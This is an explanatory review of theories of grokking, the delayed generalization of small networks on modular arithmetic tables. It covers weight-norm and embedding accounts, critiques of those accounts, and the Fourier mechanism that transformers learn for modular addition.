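# Competing explanations of grokking, 2022 to 2025

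## What grokking is and what has to be explained

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training. A network learns to answer its training examples correctly while still failing on unseen ones, then begins to answer those correctly too after a long stretch of training with no apparent improvement. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at OpenAI, described the pattern in *Grokking* in January 2022. Their workshop paper of the same title (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2021) had appeared earlier at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The name comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean understanding something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of the thing observed.

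Researchers discovered grokking by accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports the account that the team leader, Alethea Power, gave at a conference, in which a colleague went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) says that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days rather than hours. Researchers have since offered about ten explanations. No unified explanation had appeared by August 2026, according to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026).

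### Training, loss and weights

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers start the weights at random values and adjust them to fit a set of solved examples, the training data. They hold back other solved examples, the test data, and use them only to measure performance. (Power and colleagues call theirs validation data; the difference does not matter here.) A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted, and its weights are a memorizing solution. Weights that give correct answers on both are a generalizing solution.

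For a task with 97 possible answers the network produces 97 raw scores, called logits, and the answer with the highest logit counts as its choice. Accuracy is the share of examples on which that choice is right. It changes only when some example flips from wrong to right or back, so it gives no guidance for small adjustments of the weights. Training therefore works on a smoother quantity, the loss. A function called the softmax first turns the logits *o* into probabilities,

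p(answer i) = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j),

and the cross-entropy loss is the average, over the training examples, of −log p(correct answer).

Loss can change while accuracy stays the same, and much of the literature on grokking depends on how this happens. Suppose three possible answers have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first answer is correct. The softmax gives it a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If all three logits double, the probability rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14, while the accuracy stays perfect. A network that already answers every training example correctly can therefore keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits, and increasing its weights is an easy way to do that. On an unseen example with the same logits where the second answer is correct, the network is wrong, and doubling the logits raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14.

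Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting the weights. At each step the training program computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Full-batch training computes the gradient on the whole training set. Most practitioners instead use a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch, which takes less computation per step and adds noise.

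Most grokking experiments use the Adam optimizer, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. At each step, Adam moves the weight by the learning rate times m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. Because m and √v shrink together, Adam can keep taking steps of ordinary size after the gradients have become very small, as they do once the training loss is close to zero.

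The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) write it as a second term in the loss, half the squared weight norm multiplied by a constant, so that training has to balance large logits against small weights. AdamW, a variant of Adam, applies the shrinking directly to the weights. Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 in most of their experiments, which multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. Without gradient updates, a weight would fall to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay is a form of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data in needlessly complicated ways.

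### Tables with blanks to fill

The tasks are small enough to write out. Modular arithmetic works with a limited set of numbers that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when one divides it by 5. All the sums modulo 5 fit into a table of 25 cells, and a learning problem arises when some cells are blank:

| a + b | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
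|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **a = 1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **a = 2** | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **a = 3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

The filled cells are the training data and the blanks are the test data. A person who knows that the entries are numbers can fill in the blanks at once, but Power and colleagues presented every number to the networks as an abstract symbol. A network had to work out the properties of "3" from the equations in which the symbol occurred. They compare the exercise to a Sudoku.

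Their tables were larger. Nine operations used arithmetic modulo 97, among them addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials such as x² + xy + y². Three more combined permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which form the group S5, so they make 14,400 pairs. In division modulo 97, x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one suitable base, and dividing two powers means subtracting their exponents, so the division table without zero is a subtraction table modulo 96 with different labels. For a network that receives only symbols, division is therefore nearly the same task as subtraction. Power and colleagues found that the two operations did need about the same amount of data.

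The network was a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. It had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, excluding the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the symbols). It received each equation as five symbols, and only the answer counted towards loss and accuracy.

### The division run

The best-known curve in the paper comes from division modulo 97, with half of the equations used for training. Excluding division by zero, there are 9,312 equations, so the network trained on 4,656. The curve has three phases.

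In the first phase, memorization, training accuracy came close to perfect within 1,000 steps. During the plateau that followed, Power and colleagues saw very little sign of generalization up to about 100,000 steps, which is some 11,000 passes through the training data with minibatches of 512 equations. Test accuracy stayed near chance, about 1% for 97 possible answers. In the last phase, generalization, test accuracy climbed, but it came close to perfect only near 1,000,000 steps. The grokking delay is the number of steps between high training accuracy and high test accuracy, here nearly a million.

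Power and colleagues state that test accuracy began to rise only after 1,000 times more steps than training accuracy took to get near its best. The rounded figures in their caption, under 1,000 steps against 100,000, show only that the factor was at least 100 for the start of the rise. A factor of 1,000 better fits the gap between near-perfect training accuracy and near-perfect test accuracy. When Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the run in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, training accuracy was high around step 300 and test accuracy began to improve after step 100,000, a ratio of a little over 300. The delay is very long by any of these measures, but the exact multiple deserves less weight than it usually gets.

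Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then fell, a change that the plateau in test accuracy hides. The arithmetic of the doubled logits explains such a rise, because wrong answers to unseen equations get higher probabilities as the logits grow. Power and colleagues compared the curve with double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model or its training grows. They suspected that theirs was something else, since the second fall came so long after the training loss had become very small and accuracy never dipped.

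Power and colleagues trained the network in this run, the most famous example of grokking, with Adam and no weight decay. They write that they did this to emphasize how late generalization can begin; they usually used AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Every later theory therefore has to allow for grokking without an explicit rule that shrinks weights. Thilak and colleagues also used no weight decay when they repeated the run, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, saw no grokking without regularization in their own one-layer networks.

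### Data, regularizers and flat solutions

Delays of this kind were typical for all the operations, but only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and test curves ran close together. Power and colleagues measured how the delay depended on dataset size for S5, using seven random starts for each size and up to 500,000 steps. Near 25 to 30% of the data, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase from 30% down to 25%. The time to 99% *training* accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended, if anything, to shrink with less data. A smaller training set ordinarily lowers a network's final accuracy, but here final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of sizes while the time needed to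 reach it grew.

The S5 measurements appear to have used weight decay, since the appendix lists only the longer budget as a departure from the usual settings. If so, the paper's two most quoted results, the long delay and the steep dependence on data, come from different tasks and optimizers, and a theory fitted to one may not explain the other.

Some tables were harder than others. The network tended to need less data to generalize when the order of x and y made no difference to the operation. Power and colleagues attributed this partly to the transformer, which can easily ignore the order of the symbols. The network also generalized on a mixed rule, division when y is odd and subtraction when y is even. On the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, it memorized the training examples but never generalized, even when given 95% of the table.

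Power and colleagues also tested regularizers on S5, comparing nine variants of training, each limited to 100,000 steps: Adam with full batches and with minibatches, higher and lower learning rates, noise added to the updates or to the weights, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), and two kinds of weight decay. Weight decay towards zero did best, needing less than half as much data as most of the other variants. Decay towards the random starting values worked almost as well, so Power and colleagues inferred that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit. Noise also helped. The learning rate had to lie within a range of about one order of magnitude.

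Power and colleagues suggested that the noise of minibatch training may drive the network towards flatter solutions, where a small change in the weights hardly raises the loss, and that flatter solutions may generalize better. In an investigation they called preliminary, they trained networks on S5 from different random starts, all for the same number of steps, until about half had reached high test accuracy. They then measured how sharply the loss rose around each set of weights. Sharper solutions had lower test accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This result comes from a single task, and measurements at one fixed step cannot show whether a network becomes flat before or after it generalizes. Minibatch noise is also not essential, since some full-batch runs without added noise generalized when there was enough training data.

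### Four questions under one word

An explanation of grokking may answer any of several questions. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) separated three of them: how the networks generalize at all, why the time they need to do so grows without limit as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, and under what conditions generalization comes late. A fourth question is why generalization comes abruptly.

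**Why does the network generalize at all?** The network has about 400,000 weights and only a few thousand training equations, so it can memorize the training answers. Power and colleagues showed this by replacing the answers to randomly chosen training equations with wrong ones. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, wrong answers included, and up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalization on the rest of the table. Memorized answers and a working method of calculation both fit the training data perfectly, so some feature of training must favour the method. A full answer would also describe the method itself.

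An explanation of grokking must account for why the generalizing solution takes a hundred thousand steps to appear, as well as why training eventually favors it. With more data, it appears almost together with the memorizing solution. Once the training loss is near zero, there is little error left to correct, yet something must still be slowly moving the weights toward generalization. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the length of the delay as a separate, unresolved problem, on the grounds that earlier work had mostly described the learning curves or analyzed networks after they had generalized.

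The change looks abrupt partly because of how it is plotted. Researchers usually draw these curves on a logarithmic axis, where the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps takes up as much room as the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000. In the division run, the "sudden" rise lasted several times as long as the plateau before it. Accuracy also makes the change look more abrupt, because an example counts as correct only once the correct logit overtakes the others. A steady shift in the logits can therefore leave accuracy flat for a long time and then flip many examples within a short one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns that measures with such thresholds can create apparent jumps, and recommends reporting continuous quantities beside them. Continuous quantities that change steadily while test accuracy stays flat are called progress measures.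 The accuracy curve alone cannot show whether anything inside the network changes suddenly, so that has to be tested by experiment.

**Why does less data lengthen the delay?** Memorizing takes roughly the same number of steps whatever the size of the training set, so nearly all the added time comes between memorization and generalization. A satisfactory theory has to explain why the delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks toward a critical size, why the model fails to generalize below that size, and why the delay disappears when data are plentiful.

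Late rises in test accuracy may not all have the same mechanism. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) point out that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and that the gaps between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar. Two theories that seem to compete may therefore both be right, each for different experiments.

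Researchers proposed several rival explanations between May 2022 and September 2023. In May 2022 Liu, Kitouni and colleagues traced generalization to the formation of well-ordered embeddings. In June Thilak and colleagues pointed to the slingshot, a recurrent instability of adaptive optimizers such as Adam. In October *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributed grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm. Early in 2023 Nanda and colleagues analyzed networks that had learned modular addition, which means predicting the remainder of a + b after division by a prime. They found that the networks used sines and cosines to calculate the answer, and that this mechanism had developed gradually. In September Varma and colleagues proposed that memorizing and generalizing circuits (parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation) compete,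 and that the circuit that produces larger logits for the same weight norm eventually dominates.

Three more lines of work date from late 2023. According to the summary in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026), Kumar and colleagues hold that the network at first trains in a regime where it behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and generalizes only after it leaves this regime. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, proves that large starting weights combined with a small weight decay can produce grokking. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) finds it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't use a neural network.

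In 2024, Lee and colleagues sped up generalization more than fifty-fold by amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient, according to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026). At the end of 2024, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues observed in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a network's complexity rises during memorization and falls as the network generalizes. In 2025, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* added an explanation based on the limits of computer arithmetic. When the correct answer's logit far exceeds the others, rounding in the softmax can make that answer's gradient exactly zero.

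## Shrinking weights and slowly formed embeddings

Two of the 2022 explanations came from Max Tegmark's group at MIT. One, by Liu and colleagues, is based on well-ordered embeddings, and the other, in *Omnigrok*, is based on the weight norm. Most later experiments have tested the *Omnigrok* explanation, which gives a formula for the delay.

### Orderly embeddings

Liu and colleagues mainly trained a network simpler than a transformer to do ordinary addition with the numbers 0 to 9. The network looks up an embedding for each number, adds the two embeddings, and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder.

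Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training data and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs and outputs 14 each time. Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram. When all the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, every such relation holds, and the network can add any pair whose total occurred in training.

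The training data can force this arrangement. A simple example uses only the numbers 0 to 3 and assumes that the decoder never gives the same answer to two different inputs. Because 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same total, fitting both requires E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, where E₀ is the embedding of 0, and so on. Fitting 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 requires E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂. Together, these equations space the four embeddings evenly along a line. If 1 + 2 is also in the training data, the network can then answer 0 + 3 without having seen it. Without 1 + 1, the training data don't determine the position of E₀, so the network can get 0 + 3 right only by chance.

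Liu and colleagues turned this into a theory of how the embeddings move. They replaced the real training loss with an "effective loss" that leaves out the decoder:

ℓ = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² / Σ_k |E_k|²,

where the average runs over pairs of training sums with i + j = m + n. Gradient descent on this loss splits the disorder in the embeddings into independent patterns, each of which fades exponentially at its own rate. The slowest rate, *r*, determines the waiting time, which is proportional to 1/*r* divided by the learning rate. More training data supply more equations and, on average, a higher *r*. With too few equations *r* is zero, some disorder never fades, and the line never forms.

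For ten numbers there are 55 different sums, and by this calculation the data begin to determine a unique line when the network trains on about 40% of them. In trained networks, the number of steps needed for orderly embeddings rose steeply near the same fraction. The theory thus offers an explanation for the critical dataset size and for the longer wait just above it. But it matched only the trend in the measured times, and Liu and colleagues assumed the effective loss rather than deriving it from the real one. They also noted that the parallelograms need not be exact if a real decoder gives the same output for a whole region of inputs, as it may.

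The effective loss doesn't explain why memorization comes first. For that, Liu and colleagues looked at the competition between embeddings and decoder. They trained many networks with different settings and sorted the results into four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 |
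| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

A fast decoder memorized the training data before the embeddings could become orderly if weight decay was low, and couldn't even fit the training data if it was high. Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorization, and Liu and colleagues concluded that it results from badly chosen settings. Where the grokking range begins depends on their cut-off of 1,000 steps, but the settings did control the delay. A transformer learning addition modulo 53 generalized in under 1,000 steps with strong dropout, which removed the delay.

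The same transformer also provided evidence from outside the simple model. A two-dimensional projection of its embeddings showed no structure while the network was memorizing, and a circle when it generalized. This timing does not establish whether the circle caused the generalization.

### The L and the U

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final training and test loss for each norm. As the norm increases, training loss falls from a high value to near zero and stays there, so its curve looks like an L. Test loss is high at both ends and low in the middle, like a U. They call the middle region the Goldilocks zone.

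To the right of the zone, where weight norms are larger, the training loss is near zero but the test loss is high. A network that starts there soon fits the training data, and the gradient then almost vanishes. After that, only a force such as weight decay slowly moves the network towards smaller norms. On this account, grokking is the time the network takes to move from the flat part of the L-shaped training loss curve to the bottom of the U-shaped test loss curve.

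They first tested the idea on a small network that learned to imitate another network with random weights. When its weights started at half the usual norm, the learning network generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. When they started at twice the usual norm, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. It took the same time to fit the training data in every case.

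This result raises a difficulty, because the networks of Power and colleagues grokked without specially enlarged weights. *Omnigrok* attributes this to the embeddings. A decoder for *p* numbers has to distinguish a number of cases proportional to *p* when the embeddings are orderly, but proportional to *p*² when they are random, which takes larger weights. A starting norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for orderly ones, and the network grows its weights further while it memorizes. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 113, the norm rose to a peak during overfitting, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized.

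### Grokking on demand

If large weights cause the delay, enlarging them should produce grokking in tasks that don't normally show it. Liu and colleagues tried three.

"Omnigrok: Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data" trained a network on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after multiplying the network's starting weights by a constant. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later.

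In the IMDb experiment, a network with weights six times the usual size was trained on 1,000 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. It fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, without a sharp jump. The comparison run showed no delay, but it differed in two respects, with standard-sized weights and no weight decay.

The third task was to predict a property of small molecules from the QM9 database. With 200 training examples and weights three times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. Neither this run nor the comparison run used weight decay. Liu and colleagues inferred that training itself must have some implicit regularizing effect, but did not identify it.

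They also removed grokking where it normally occurs. When they started the modulo-113 transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and held the norm there, training and test accuracy rose almost together. This is the strongest result in the paper, because changing the supposed cause nearly eliminated the delay. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method makes training unstable and that an abrupt transition remains.

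### How long the weights take to shrink

The account leads to a formula. Suppose the network has fitted its training data so well that the gradient of the loss no longer matters. Weight decay then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. A norm that starts at w₀ is, after *t* steps,

w_t = w₀ (1 − ηλ)^t.

To find when it reaches the edge of the Goldilocks zone, w_c, one sets w_t = w_c and takes logarithms. For small ηλ, −ln(1 − ηλ) is very nearly ηλ, so

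t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / (ηλ).

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, halving the norm takes 0.693 / 0.001, or about 693 steps. At a weight decay of 0.1 it takes about 6,930, and at zero it never happens. The starting norm matters less, because the number of steps depends on its logarithm. At a decay of 1, correcting a norm that is ten times too large takes about 2,300 steps, only 3.3 times as many as correcting one that is two times too large.

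Liu and colleagues found that the modulo-113 transformer's time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. On MNIST, the relation held for weight decay between 0.1 and 1, but with very little decay the network generalized sooner than this relation predicts.

The logarithm also creates a problem. At a weight decay of 1, a delay of 100,000 steps would require the norm to shrink by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is out of the question. Free shrinking can account for delays of a few thousand steps at that setting, and something else has to account for longer ones. *Omnigrok* offers a candidate. In its simplified picture the network shrinks freely only until the training loss begins to rise again. From there it slides along a boundary on which weight decay and the loss gradient balance, and its embeddings become more orderly as it goes. The total time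 is

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ),

where L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the disorder to remove from the embeddings, and θ is the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. Less training data makes the boundary steeper, and tan θ grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees. The formula thus allows very long delays near the critical dataset size. Liu and colleagues derived it from a two-dimensional sketch of a small network, though, and did not use it to predict the delay of any particular run.

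### The Norm-Separation Delay Law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), by Truong and colleagues in Hanoi, tries to turn the shrinking argument into a theorem. (Proofs of delay bounds also exist for ridge regression, a linear model with the same penalty on large weights.) The law reads

T_grok − T_mem = Θ( (1/γ) · ln( ‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖² ) ),

where the left side is the grokking delay, γ is the rate of shrinking per step, and the two norms are those of the memorizing and the generalizing solution. The symbol Θ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. A second theorem states that, when weight decay is positive, a delay can occur only if the memorizing solution has the larger norm.

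The proof bounds the time that weight decay takes to bring the norm down. The claim that the network generalizes once the norm has fallen that far rests on further assumptions about where the memorizing and generalizing solutions lie. The proof also treats the network as linear near the memorizing solution. The paper's sufficient condition for this approximation is a width far above 2,000, but the networks in its experiments had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues instead justify the approximation by how closely the measured norms followed an exponential curve.

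Their 293 training runs partly support the law. Most trained a one-layer transformer with AdamW on half of an addition table. Ten runs with addition modulo 97 and a weight decay of 1 had a mean delay of 1,000 steps. Across weight decays from 0.1 to 1, the authors multiplied the delay by the weight decay and divided it by the logarithm of the squared-norm ratio. If the weights only shrank, the result would be 500 at their learning rate of 0.001. They measured between 434 and 625, so the simple derivation works well in this range.

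This kind of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The norm after generalization came from the same runs, so the match mainly confirms that the norm shrank at a steady rate between memorization and generalization. It would hold for any event at that time. A version that uses only what is known at memorization is a fairer test, and its predictions were off by 35% on average.

The paper's comparison of shrinking rates is also doubtful. The squared norm fell by 0.14% per step, and the paper attributes the excess over 0.1% to an accelerating effect of AdamW. But weight decay that shrinks the norm by 0.1% shrinks its square by 0.2%. The squared norm therefore shrank more slowly than it would have under weight decay alone, as one would expect if the loss gradient resisted the shrinking.

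The formula's predictions were least accurate for changes in the learning rate. Reducing the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should multiply the time to generalize by ten, but the mean time rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 57. At weight decays of 0.01 and below, no network generalized within 15,000 steps. The paper attributes this to the lack of a norm gap, but at a decay of 0.01 the norm takes about 69,000 steps just to halve, so the runs were too short to test this explanation.

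One failure to grok did fit the theory. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on only a few input bits, the networks generalized when they memorized or earlier, and their norm then grew in all 15 runs.

### Generalization with a growing norm

The most direct objection is that some networks grok while their weights grow. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks trained on modular addition and subtraction, with Adam and no weight decay, that generalized late even though their weight norm increased throughout training. The famous division run of Power and colleagues also had no weight decay. *Omnigrok* can appeal to implicit regularization in such cases, as it does for the molecules, but implicit regularization that shrinks the weights cannot explain a run in which they never shrink. The theorem about norm separation is consistent with these runs only because it assumes positive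 weight decay.

Other studies also suggest that grokking doesn't require a shrinking weight norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues summarize two of them in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). Golechha (2024) found grokking on MNIST and IMDb outside the expected range of norms, even without weight decay and with a growing norm, and concluded that the norm accompanies grokking without causing it. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm* (2025), Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with regularizers that favour other properties, such as having few nonzero weights, and the ordinary norm often grew while their networks generalized. Kumar and colleagues also observed a growing norm in polynomial regression.

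Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, separated the effect of the weight norm from that of the network's structure. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, deleted the weights that ended up smallest, returned the rest to their starting values, and trained again. The thinned network learned the training and test sums at almost the same time. Because thinning lowers the norm, they also trained full networks with starting weights scaled down to the same norm. These still generalized much later than the thinned network. Networks thinned to the same degree by standard methods, which choose the weights to delete before training, did no better than the full network.

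In a further experiment, they took a network that had memorized its training data and trained only the choice of which weights to delete, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Test accuracy reached 92% on average, so the memorizing network already contained most of a generalizing network.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the norm is insufficient to explain the delay. Their control supports this for the *starting* norm, but it is weaker evidence about the norm during training, because they matched the networks' norms only at the start. The norms then changed freely, and in all the networks they fell to similar values as test accuracy rose. Deleting weights also lowers the norm, so the 92% result doesn't fully separate the two factors either.

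### Holding the norm in place

To address the dispute, Truong and colleagues first let networks train freely on modular addition and recorded the norm at which each generalized. For a given task and weight decay, this norm varied by only 1 to 2% when they changed the amount of training data. They then trained networks from the same random starts and, once these had memorized the training data, held the norm at a chosen multiple of the norm at which they had generalized in free training. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 runs.

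| Held norm, relative to the free run | Fully connected network | Attention network without layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so they did not have to reach a critical norm first. But the time to generalize grew roughly exponentially with the norm at which the weights were held, and a modestly higher norm added tens of thousands of steps. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, the fully connected network at its highest norm would have appeared not to generalize at all. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they had earlier interpreted it that way.

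When they rescaled the weights once and then let the norm change freely, the time to generalize stayed within about 15% of the free run, because training soon restored the old norm. This explains why the scaled-down networks of Minegishi and colleagues gained so little. It also counts against *Omnigrok*'s emphasis on the starting norm, at least for modular addition, where small starting weights brought no lasting advantage.

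The weight norm controls the pace of generalization only in some networks. Layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, rescales the signals inside the network, which cancels much of the effect of the weights' size. In networks that use it, holding the norm of one part high delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two. The experiments also come from a single group, which used very small networks and has not settled on one cause. The group's *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that, at matched norms, the signal just before generalization was a change in the network's internal representation, measured by its entropy. A large norm can therefore slow generalization, but the network also has to build a suitable representation, which it can do at many norms.

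### Transplanted embeddings

Xu and colleagues tested the role of the representation by supplying it in advance. They trained a fully connected network on a quarter of the addition table modulo 113 and represented the numbers in four ways. The network grokked with arbitrary labels and with embeddings from an OpenAI language model, which carry general information about numbers. With binary digits, test accuracy improved continuously, and with sines and cosines of suitable frequencies, the network memorized and generalized at the same time. Binary digits did not remove the abrupt transition in modular multiplication, so the benefit depends on the task. Carefully tuning the size of the starting weights did not eliminate grokking either.

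Suitable embeddings are rarely known in advance, so Xu and colleagues' method, GrokTransfer, gets them from a smaller network. It trains the small network until that network performs clearly better than chance on unseen examples. It then copies the embeddings into a larger network, using a random matrix to adjust their width, and trains the larger network. In one experiment, an eight-layer transformer generalized with little delay after receiving embeddings from a three-layer network that had only just reached 30% test accuracy. Training both networks took 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer alone.

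They also proved a theorem for a simpler task, in which the answer is the product of two signs hidden among thousands of noisy inputs. A network with three hidden units can't exceed 75% accuracy on this task. But a larger network that is given the small network's features fits the training data and generalizes almost perfectly after one step of gradient descent. The theorem assumes, based on experiments, that the small network learns good enough features, and doesn't prove that it will.

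These results show that changing the embeddings changes the delay, an intervention missing from the 2022 work on embeddings. They don't explain how a network finds good embeddings. When Xu and colleagues copied embeddings from successive stages of the small network's training, the large network came close to perfect test accuracy with minimal delay only if the small one had already grokked. The delay still occurred, but in the small network, whose whole training took less than three seconds.

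## The Fourier algorithm inside networks that add modulo a prime

Xu and colleagues removed the delay by supplying sines and cosines as inputs. Networks that receive only arbitrary symbols can learn these functions during training. Nanda and colleagues discovered this by working out how a small transformer that had grokked modular addition computes its answers.

### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle 2πa/p, and adding b means turning by 2πb/p. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums wrap around at p. The angles can also be multiplied by a whole number k, called the frequency, which puts a at 2πka/p. The shorthand for 2πk/p is w_k.

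The network's calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for a few frequencies, and does the same for b.
2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products, in effect using two school identities, where α stands for w_k a and β for w_k b:
   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer multiplies the two results by cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c), which are fixed weights, and adds them. A third identity makes the total cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

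The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the chosen frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so every term is largest when c is the remainder of a + b divided by the prime.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. At frequency 1, the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for the number 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for the number 5. The identities in step 2 give 0.623 and 0.782, which are the cosine and sine for the number 1. Step 3 then scores the seven candidates:

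| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. With two, the lead grows to 1.60 because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. Using more than one frequency matters more when p is larger. With p = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. With frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

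### The evidence from a trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, using AdamW, full batches and a weight decay of 1. They examined its weights with the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives each one's strength. A list of 113 numbers has 56 distinct nonzero frequencies. The trained embeddings had appreciable strength at only six of them, and the later layers used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

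The multiplication happens partly in the attention heads, which normally set how much each input symbol contributes to the result. In two of the four heads, both the size of a contribution and its content were waves of the same frequency, so the heads produced products of sines and cosines. The next layer has 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative results to zero (a function called ReLU). For 433 of them, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in output. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million logits.

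A good fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation, so the researchers also deleted parts of the network's signals, a procedure called ablation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%. The loss was already only 0.00000024, so the improvement mainly indicates that the network didn't need the deleted parts. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

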